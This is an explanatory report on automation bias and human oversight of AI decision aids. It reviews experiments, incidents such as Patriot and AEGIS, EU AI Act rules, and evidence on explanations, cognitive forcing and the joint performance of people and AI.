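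Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is good advice for a system that is often wrong in cases new to its users. If the system is nearly always right, the extra benefit of a command could outweigh the occasional larger loss. A buyer would need local error rates to judge whether it does.

### Three degrees of support in one experiment

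In Manzey's first experiment, on the simulated spacecraft, the 42 students who had an aid were split into three groups of 14. For the first group, the aid gave only a diagnosis. For the second, it also listed actions for the student to carry out. For the third, it carried out those actions itself once the student approved.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis and actions on approval |
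| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid gave students the best results while it worked, and the lightest workload. Students in that group also accepted diagnoses faster, although the diagnoses were the same for everyone. On the hardest faults they skipped more checks, mainly those that required adjusting the system to see what happened. Even so, they followed the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results don't support the idea that withholding a recommendation protects people from a wrong diagnosis.

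The two studies may disagree because the pilots had to act within seconds, while the students had time to check. Or the wrong diagnosis itself may have caused most of the errors in the spacecraft study, since all three aids gave the same one. In that case, a hospital that removes "give antibiotics" from the screen but leaves "sepsis" may do little to reduce over-trust.

The approval group had another disadvantage, which appeared when the aid was removed in the final block. Thanks to practice, the other two groups controlled the oxygen considerably better than they had at the start, but the approval group controlled it slightly worse. Its members could still diagnose faults, and their performance declined only in the part of the job that the aid had done for them.

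There is little evidence on vetoes. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a similar task in which people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed completely. One explanation is that the veto period had a fixed length, so nobody could finish sooner by agreeing quickly. Practice effects make that result harder to interpret, but a fixed pause is easy to try wherever a short delay does no harm.

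### Does more automation make failures worse?

The usual theory is that more automation improves performance while the aid works but worsens it after the aid fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated those ranks with the results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 with performance while the aid worked and −0.34 with performance after it failed. More automation also tended to reduce workload and people's awareness of what was going on.

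The losses were greatest in comparisons between aids that only gave information and aids that recommended or took action. In those comparisons, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the experiments measured such performance, and both came from Manzey's group. The correlation also applies to people who had to take over when an aid stopped working, which they could hardly fail to notice. Analysts get no such warning when a diagnosis is wrong, so the correlation is a poor guide to how often they would accept one.

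Another weakness is that most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no detectable difference in the other two.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Contrary to the theory, the crews were more aware of the situation when more was automated, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as predicted.

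Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the automation, which kept working and helped crews carry out procedures. Working automation should help people deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the automation itself misleads them. They add that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the theory.

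The objection about the valve is strong. It shows that the theory hasn't been tested in a real control room, but it doesn't refute it. A plant manager can expect more automation to help on ordinary days, but we don't yet know how much worse it makes the bad days for experienced staff.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale of automation is very useful to designers. They quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots switch functions on and off in combinations that fit no simple ranking. A ward system that pages a physician automatically, suggests a diagnosis and takes no action on medication doesn't fit one either. It is better to choose a row of the first table for each function separately.

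### The setting on the machine and the practice around it

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both offer roughly the same modes. An operator can identify radar contacts by hand, leave identification to the system but decide when to fire, or let the system fire unless somebody stops it.

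Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and a later review criticised the training for drilling routines instead of judgement. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode. It misidentified a contact and a person confirmed the engagement, so the system in practice made a decision that was formally the person's.

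The Navy trained its crews to distrust the equipment and had several sailors work on each identification. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

The two disasters show that a buyer who chooses the "a person must approve" option still doesn't know whether the person or the system will make the decision in practice, because that depends on training, workload and what the organisation rewards. Two cases can't establish which approach is safer.

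### Calling the output advice

Suppliers often describe their products as *decision support*, meaning that the output is advice and the user makes the decision. This label makes the user formally responsible, but it doesn't necessarily lead anyone to check the output. Many of Manzey's students followed the wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning to check each one.

The label on a result can change what people do with it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, showed this with 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's practices. Each physician read six invented cases of possible urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative test result and answered again. About half of the physicians were told that the result came from an AI tool that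 analysed patients' records, and the rest that it came from a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time.

The stated accuracy was identical, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same correct answer for both:

New odds after a positive result = old odds × 0.8 / 0.4 = old odds × 2

New odds after a negative result = old odds × 0.2 / 0.6 = old odds × 1/3

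The negative result is the more informative of the two. For a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection, the table applies the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians who saw a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians who saw an AI result | 65% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick results almost perfectly. Across all the cases, they moved their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by about 11 after an AI result, which is 41% less. Much of the gap arose because about a third of the physicians who saw the AI tool more or less ignored it, compared with 7% for the dipstick. Those who did use the AI tool still gave its negative results too little weight.

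Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick test, so their caution about AI probably led to more unnecessary prescriptions. This caution was not a sign of better judgement, since the physicians who ignored the tool prescribed much like the others in their real practices.

In further cases, physicians saw both results together. Some read on every screen that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still moved their estimates as far as colleagues who believed the two results were independent. In a separate comparison of low-risk cases, adding a positive dipstick to an equally accurate positive AI result nearly doubled prescriptions. An analyst who "confirms" a diagnosis with data the system has already used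 also counts the same evidence twice.

The AI tool was also new to the physicians, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its being AI from the effect of its being unfamiliar. Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they had been taught nothing similar about the tool. Huang and colleagues think this explains why the physicians neglected its negative results, and note that repeated use with feedback could change the pattern. The physicians also only read about the tool on paper and did not use it.

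A group can contain people who ignore a system and people who accept whatever it suggests, and a single physician may do both on different days. The Danish results therefore don't necessarily conflict with earlier experiments in which radiologists and physicians followed wrong AI suggestions. Telling everyone that the output is "only advice" would push them all to rely on it less. This might help those who accept every suggestion a little, but it would worsen the problem among those who ignore the system.

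### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most explicit duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

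None of this applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which includes both articles. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure and credit assessment (previously 2 August 2026)
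- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a grace period protects some systems already on the market. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud alerts may not be subject to Article 14 at all.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus provided more time without fixing the Act, and that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

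American rules focus instead on whether a clinician could check the software's output. A 2016 law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on the software. A product can meet this condition even if clinicians are always too busy to do the review. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

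In their 2011 model-risk guidance for banks, US regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get it changed. This applies to the model as a whole, so a bank could comply and still give investigators only two minutes per alert.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles ask operators to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure a plant can run safely when the AI fails. The second request is more useful because it still protects the plant when the person makes a mistake.

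### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policies with this requirement and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person, who had no real means of correcting the system.

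The evidence on wrong diagnoses supports the first part of this argument. The British Post Office is a grim example of the shifting of blame, although its software was not AI. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system led to 736 people who ran local branches being wrongfully prosecuted. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were stealing than that the software was faulty.

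One reply is that imperfect review is still better than none. At Michigan's benefits agency, fraud findings that an investigator had seen were upheld far more often than those made by the computer alone. Even if the two sets of cases differed, it would be hard to argue that claimants were better off without the investigators. Green could answer that the agency still had to reverse 44% of the findings an investigator had seen, and that an agency can keep such a program running more easily when it can say an investigator was involved.

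Which side is right depends on what the agency would do without the rule. If it would automate the decision anyway, requiring a person to be involved reduces the harm. If it would have rejected the system as too inaccurate, the requirement gives it an excuse to use it. Both situations surely occur, but nobody has counted how often.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it asks for competence and authority, not just a signature. But Article 14 requires a system that people are able to oversee, and a supplier could meet that requirement on paper without showing that users catch errors in practice. Green's proposal fills this gap by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Public review suits government better than a hospital ward. It is reasonable to expect the evidence from anyone,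 although waiting for it delays an improvement if the system already does better than unaided staff.

### When an analyst can really overrule the system

The analyst first needs enough time to review the alert. In the invented example, a review takes 20 minutes, so a ten-minute veto period ends before she can finish. The organisation can check for this problem before launch by comparing the hours of review that the alerts require with the hours that staff have, on both average and bad shifts.

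The analyst also needs information about both the case and the system. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new flight-control software pushed their noses down. According to Kahn and colleagues, pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not properly told them about the change, and they did not respond as the company had assumed.

A system's design can determine how much authority its operator has. Kahn and colleagues contrast Boeing's traditional approach, which lets a pilot insist on going past a limit, with that of Airbus, whose aircraft block commands that would take them outside safe flight. Both makers have excellent safety records, so an analyst doesn't need the power to override everything, but she does need to know exactly what she can override. Colleagues can also take authority away. At Enbridge, a supervisor approved another start of the pipeline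 although the operator thought it might be leaking.

Protection from blame is the condition organisations most easily overlook. Suppose an analyst believes a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being wrong, and that wrongly accepting it would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. She should reject it. But if her employer punishes a wrong rejection five times as severely as a wrong acceptance, she protects herself by accepting it, and would do so unless the chance of error exceeded 5/6, or about 83%. Two radiologists in Kim's study described this kind of pressure when they said they would follow up AI findings they doubted. None of the Danish physicians mentioned liability when asked what they had considered, and Huang and colleagues point out that Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning fault to individual staff.

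An employer can reduce the pressure by judging the analyst's decisions on what she knew at the time, whether or not she agreed with the system, and by asking for a written reason in both cases. If the employer can't give her the time, information or authority she needs, it should stop naming her as the safeguard. It could instead limit the system to actions that are easy to undo, or have it flag cases without naming a cause. Either way, the managers who decided to use the system should be responsible for the errors she had no chance to catch.

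## Choosing what analysts see, and when

An organisation that leaves the decision with an analyst still chooses what the system shows her. It can attach an explanation or a probability to the diagnosis, hide the diagnosis until she has formed her own view, or display the evidence against it. Each option takes some of her time. Explanations are probably the most popular option, but they can make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject.

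### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

A system that explains a wrong diagnosis usually lists the findings that fit it and leaves out those that don't. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effect on 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without the answer of an AI system that classified ten of them correctly. One group saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The others saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model.

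| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped people most when the system was right, raising accuracy by 4.8 points over the bare answer, and harmed them most when it was wrong, lowering it by 6.5. It had the best overall result because the system was right five times in six, although the overall differences between displays could be due to chance. If those effects held at other levels of system accuracy, the explanation would raise average accuracy wherever the system was right more than about 58% of the time. But people improved mainly by following the system more often. An organisation that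 wants its analysts to do that could automate the decision and save their time.

People trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. The explanations more often relied on a real criterion applied to an unclear image than on invented signs of disease, which were rare. For example, GPT-4V supported a wrong melanoma verdict by noting that the two halves of a mole didn't match. A reader without training can look at the mole, see some asymmetry and feel that she has checked the explanation.

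Physicians seemed much more resistant. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, and wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy. But the task was so hard that the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without help, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Columbia DBMI, which reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, therefore overstates the result when it describes expertise as a "firewall". A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the value of experience, because the students did the same task and deferred to the system more.

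Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy improved by about eight points less with written explanations, but the margin of error runs from 21 points less to four points more. This is only weak evidence that explanations make physicians less accurate, but it gives a buyer no reason to expect that they make them more accurate. With written explanations, physicians' confidence did track their accuracy better than it did without AI.

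Other research mostly supports this. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heat maps. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Changing the length of explanations doesn't easily solve the problem either, since complex ones overloaded people and very simple ones misled them most.

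Dermatology also supplies a counter-example. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations that pointed to specific features in the terms dermatologists use. The explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly raise accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested 76 dermatologists and found that they were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a particular feature in a particular place can look there and check.

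### Making the answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, a person told only that the maze has a way out has to solve it herself or take the answer on trust. If the system draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Even a perfectly accurate list of the factors that influenced the system doesn't help in this way, because it describes how the system reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

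Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research, including tasks in fraud detection and sepsis treatment. People given explanations outperformed both unaided people and the system alone in only eight of them. In three of those eight, people also did so when they saw only the system's answer and confidence. The other five all used explanations that let people check the answer, such as a maze path or a quoted passage that answers a factual question.

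The pattern is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. Beating both the person and the system is also a demanding standard, and an aid can be useful without meeting it. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly in five maze experiments with 731 people. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where following a drawn path saved work, the explanation reduced over-trust. It also worked better when it was easier to read, and people checked more when a correct answer paid more.

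Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. That would explain many of the disappointing results with explanations, because reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. In the invented example, one diagnosis in ten is wrong, so an analyst who takes six minutes per check spends an hour for every error she finds. Shortening each check to one minute cuts that to ten minutes and makes her much more likely to keep checking.

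Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but few diagnoses can be checked so easily. Even in a maze, a path that runs into a wall shows only that the system's route is wrong, not that the maze has no exit. Likewise, a physician who refutes a diagnosis of sepsis has not shown that the patient is well.

### What a probability can and can't do

An analyst can use calibrated probabilities to decide which diagnoses to spend time checking. Suppose the system in the invented example assigns a high probability to 60 of the 80 diagnoses on true alerts and a lower probability to the other 20.

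| Invented example, one week | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong | Probability shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 60 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| Low confidence | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |

Analysts could catch six of the eight errors by checking only the 20 low-confidence diagnoses, which is a quarter of the work. The other two errors are among the diagnoses labeled 97%. Like a calibrated alert score, that figure is accurate for the group but doesn't show which diagnoses are wrong, so an analyst would have to check about 30 of them to find one error. Analysts can identify a confident error only from evidence about the particular case.

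The screen also has to make clear what the probability refers to. "Sepsis, 90%" could mean that the system names the right cause in 90% of real incidents, as it does in the invented example. A nurse would probably read it as a 90% chance that this patient has sepsis. But only 72 of the 575 alerts, about 12.5%, are both real and correctly diagnosed, so she would overestimate the chance about sevenfold. The screen needs to show one figure for the chance that there is an incident and another for the chance that the named cause is right if there is one.

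A language model's fluent prose can hide its uncertainty. Orson Xu, lead author on the dermatology study, told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes advise people not to rely heavily on its answer. Such advice would help when the system has some evidence that its answer may be wrong, as with the six errors in the second row, but not with the two in the first.

### Who goes first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields.

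*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports the experiment that most later work cites. Its analysis covers 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when its confidence was low. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

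| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It made no difference to the share of right answers overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing, so the extra caution made them miss some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the note about low confidence did not significantly improve on the plain explanation.

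Those implied figures suggest that forcing would slightly lower average accuracy if the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, and would break even at an error rate of about 21%. The estimate is rough, but it shows why forcing may not be worthwhile on every case when the AI is usually right. A smaller drawback is the added time, since a 30-second wait on each of the invented system's 575 alerts would take nearly five hours a week.

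Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who also gained less from forcing in Buçinca's experiment. Perhaps making people think helps little when they have no good way to work out the answer.

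Another way to make people think through a problem is to show them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Fewer people accepted wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. Withholding part of the explanation makes little sense in tasks like these, where people can quickly check the full answer.

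When professionals answer before seeing an AI's advice, the bigger problem may be that they ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 clinicians read scans, heart traces or endoscopy videos, recorded a diagnosis, and then saw an AI's opinion. The AI was usually about 80% accurate. When the two disagreed, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. Clinicians who were right at first mostly resisted wrong advice, but in most of the experiments those who were wrong also tended to resist good advice. Accuracy rose by only about 3.5 percentage points.

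Cabitza and colleagues also report that clinicians used the advice appropriately in 28% of cases. That figure understates how well the clinicians did. When a clinician and the AI agreed on the right answer, Cabitza and colleagues counted it as a success only if the clinician became more confident.

Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders, but showing the AI's answer first made people more deferential. They counted people as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians who received written explanations. Romeo and Conti describe an earlier comparison, on scans and heart traces, in which seeing the AI's answer first improved average accuracy but also gave its errors more influence. So the order affects which errors people make more consistently than how many they make.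 In another experiment Romeo and Conti review, people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look before the AI's answer appeared, and followed the AI more when they had to decide quickly afterwards.

The case for having analysts make their own assessment before seeing the system's is strongest when the system may have missed something. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models engineers listing the hazards of a new machine. An engineer who starts from an AI's list spends most of her time checking its entries and little looking for other hazards. The model assumes that an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI alone finds 65%. Together they find 68% if she reviews the AI's list, and 90% if she writes her own list first and the AI suggests additions. These results depend on assumptions, including that reviewing the AI's list leaves her with about a sixth of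 her usual ability to find what it missed, even before accounting for any lost time. Nobody has measured that figure in safety engineering, though the mechanism is plausible.

An analyst can't assess a flagged case entirely before seeing the monitoring system's view, because she knows from the alert that something may be wrong. The system can still hold back its diagnosis until she has named a cause. To assess the 9,425 unflagged cases first, she would have to read every record, which is the work the organisation bought the system to avoid.

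### Showing what would refute the diagnosis

An analyst who wants to test a diagnosis needs the readings that would be different if it were wrong. Bahner's team listed these readings for every fault in its simulated spacecraft to score students' checking, and a designer could put the same kind of list on the screen. The display should also show other possible causes and mark any data that are missing or old.

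*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two proposals of this kind. *Defeaters* are built-in warnings that give a reason to doubt the system's output. An undercutting defeater questions the data, for example by noting that a blood count is 18 hours old. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for an incompatible cause, such as a laboratory result that fits bleeding better than sepsis. A *reflection machine* instead asks questions, such as what else could explain the readings or which facts about the patient the system may have overlooked.

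The proposals suit different errors. A rebutting defeater shows contrary evidence to analysts who would otherwise never look at it. Other analysts see the evidence and follow the system anyway, as one of Manzey's students did. For them, the screen would have to require an explanation of the contradiction before they go ahead.

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that questions don't help when someone has to act within seconds, that too many warnings overload people, and that staff may learn to click through them. They suggest varying the follow-up questions according to the analyst's answers. They also argue that a reflection machine is less likely to mislead than a diagnostic system because it produces questions rather than statements of fact. But the questions still direct attention. If they cover infection and bleeding but not a blood clot in the lung, a physician may be less likely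 to think of the clot.

Jovchevski and colleagues did not test these proposals, but the dermatology experiment gives them some indirect support. The similar images in that experiment always had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people therefore saw several real melanomas beside a harmless mole, and their accuracy fell slightly further than when they saw only the AI's answer. Images of both conditions might have worked better. Zewe suggests a similar approach for clinicians, in which they give their hypothesis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

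The system can choose which contrary evidence to show, or physicians or engineers can write a fixed list for each diagnosis. A system that has mistaken bleeding for sepsis may also miss the signs of bleeding, in which case it won't show them as evidence against sepsis. A fixed list doesn't depend on the system detecting its mistake, but the organisation has to keep the list up to date, and a cause that isn't on it becomes easier to overlook.

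A general warning that the system can be wrong takes much less effort, but the evidence that it works is mixed. It had little effect on Bahner's students. In a hiring experiment with 93 people that Romeo and Conti review, participants checked recommendations more thoroughly after learning about possible errors, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

### One alert on two screens

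Suppose the system in the invented example flags a man two days after a hip operation. He is bleeding internally, but the system diagnoses sepsis. The table shows how two screens might present the alert to a physician.

| Invented alert | Bare verdict | Screen built for checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | "Sepsis: high risk" | "Possible sepsis" |
| Track record | Not shown | 14% of alerts are real; in those, the named cause is right 90% of the time |
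| Fits the diagnosis | Not shown | Pulse 118, blood pressure 92/55 |
| Doesn't fit | Not shown | Haemoglobin down from 12.4 to 8.9 g/dL since yesterday; temperature normal |
| Other causes to rule out | Not shown | Internal bleeding (he takes a blood thinner), dehydration |
| Missing | Not shown | No lactate test; no record of a wound check today |

When the physician sees only the verdict, she has to open the vital signs, laboratory results, drug chart and surgeon's notes, which takes about six minutes. If she is busy, she may notice the fast pulse, decide it confirms sepsis and order antibiotics.

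The other screen lets her see the problem in about a minute. A normal temperature doesn't rule out sepsis, but a sharp fall in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, suggests that he is losing blood. Each reading should have a time and a link to the original laboratory or monitor record, so that she can verify the system's diagnosis against the source data rather than the system's own summary.

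The designer also has to avoid combining all this into a single score. In the hiring experiment, people spent less time checking when a dashboard merged several ratings into one number. Their decisions were no worse, but a single number for this patient would hide the one reading that shows the bleeding.

### Which alerts should get the slower check

Checking 575 alerts a week takes about 10 hours at one minute each and about 58 hours at six minutes each. The better screen therefore saves about 48 hours a week, which is more than one full-time analyst's work, or about $2,900 at the price of a review in the invented example. The saving comes only from the part of the 20-minute review in which the analyst compares the alert with the record. Examining a patient or phoning a customer takes just as long with either screen.

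The organisation can use some of that time for a slower procedure on the alerts that matter most. The screen could show the readings straight away but hold back the diagnosis until the analyst is ready to act. She would then write down what she thinks is wrong, see the system's diagnosis with the evidence for and against it, and resolve any disagreement. In the invented example, analysts act on about 130 alerts a week, 80 real and 50 false. If the procedure takes six minutes per alert, it adds 13 hours a week, for a total of about 23.

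Those 130 alerts include all eight wrong diagnoses and all 50 needless actions. The 13 hours cost about $780 and a needless action costs $1,000, so the procedure recovers its cost if it prevents one of the 50. It may also lead analysts to reject some correct diagnoses, as the clinicians in Cabitza's study did, and the organisation has to count that loss too.

Not all of the 130 need the slower procedure. It makes most sense when the action is hard to undo, such as closing an account or operating on a patient, and the analyst has enough evidence to form her own view. It makes little sense before a blood test or a phone call, which are themselves ways of checking. If delay is dangerous, the analyst should take a reversible step first. In the Enbridge spill, the operators needed to stop the pumps before thinking the problem through, because six minutes of thought with the pumps running would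 have added about 40,000 gallons to the spill.

The harm that a wrong action would do is a better basis for choosing cases than the system's confidence. High-confidence diagnoses are usually right, but exempting them would leave out the errors that analysts are least likely to look for. A wrong action also does the same harm however confident the system was.

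## Testing analysts and system together before use

A screen built for checking is useful only if analysts check. An organisation can find out whether they do before launch through *joint testing*, in which analysts work with the system switched on through cases whose true cause the organisation already knows. A silent trial can't replace this, because staff never see the system's output.

### Why two accuracy figures don't predict the joint result

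The table shows how people and AI systems did on four tasks, alone and together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe the first two, which one research team ran with the same interface and the same AI accuracy. The medical tasks come from Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

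| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The knee and spine readers started within three points of each other, as did their AI systems, but when readers and AI worked together, their results were 11 points apart.

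Suppose an analyst forms her own view, sees the system's, and changes her mind only when the two differ. Then:

Gain over the system alone = share of cases where she rightly overrules it − share where she wrongly overrules it

Gain over the analyst alone = share of cases where she rightly switches to its answer − share where she wrongly switches

The analyst and system together outperform each of them alone only if both gains are positive. Overall accuracy is not enough to determine either gain, because both depend on which cases the analyst and the system each get wrong and which answer the analyst chooses when they disagree. Campagner's counts of those disagreements explain the two medical results.

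| When clinician and AI disagreed | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right: clinician switched to its answer | 46 of 284 (16%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| AI wrong: clinician kept the right answer | 202 of 223 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Both groups resisted wrong advice equally well, but the knee readers also rejected most of the good advice. In all four of Campagner and colleagues' studies where the pair did worse than the AI, clinicians lost far more cases by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Cabitza and colleagues reported much the same pattern, probably from six of the same seven studies. This pattern is evidence against Campagner and colleagues' own explanation for such failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The spinal test used only 12 images, so its large gain may not recur in a larger test.

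### How often the pair beats the better partner

The 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI. Both report effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
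| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better partner alone (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than whichever partner was better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Campagner's seven studies also showed gains in the three where clinicians were more accurate than the AI and losses in the other four.

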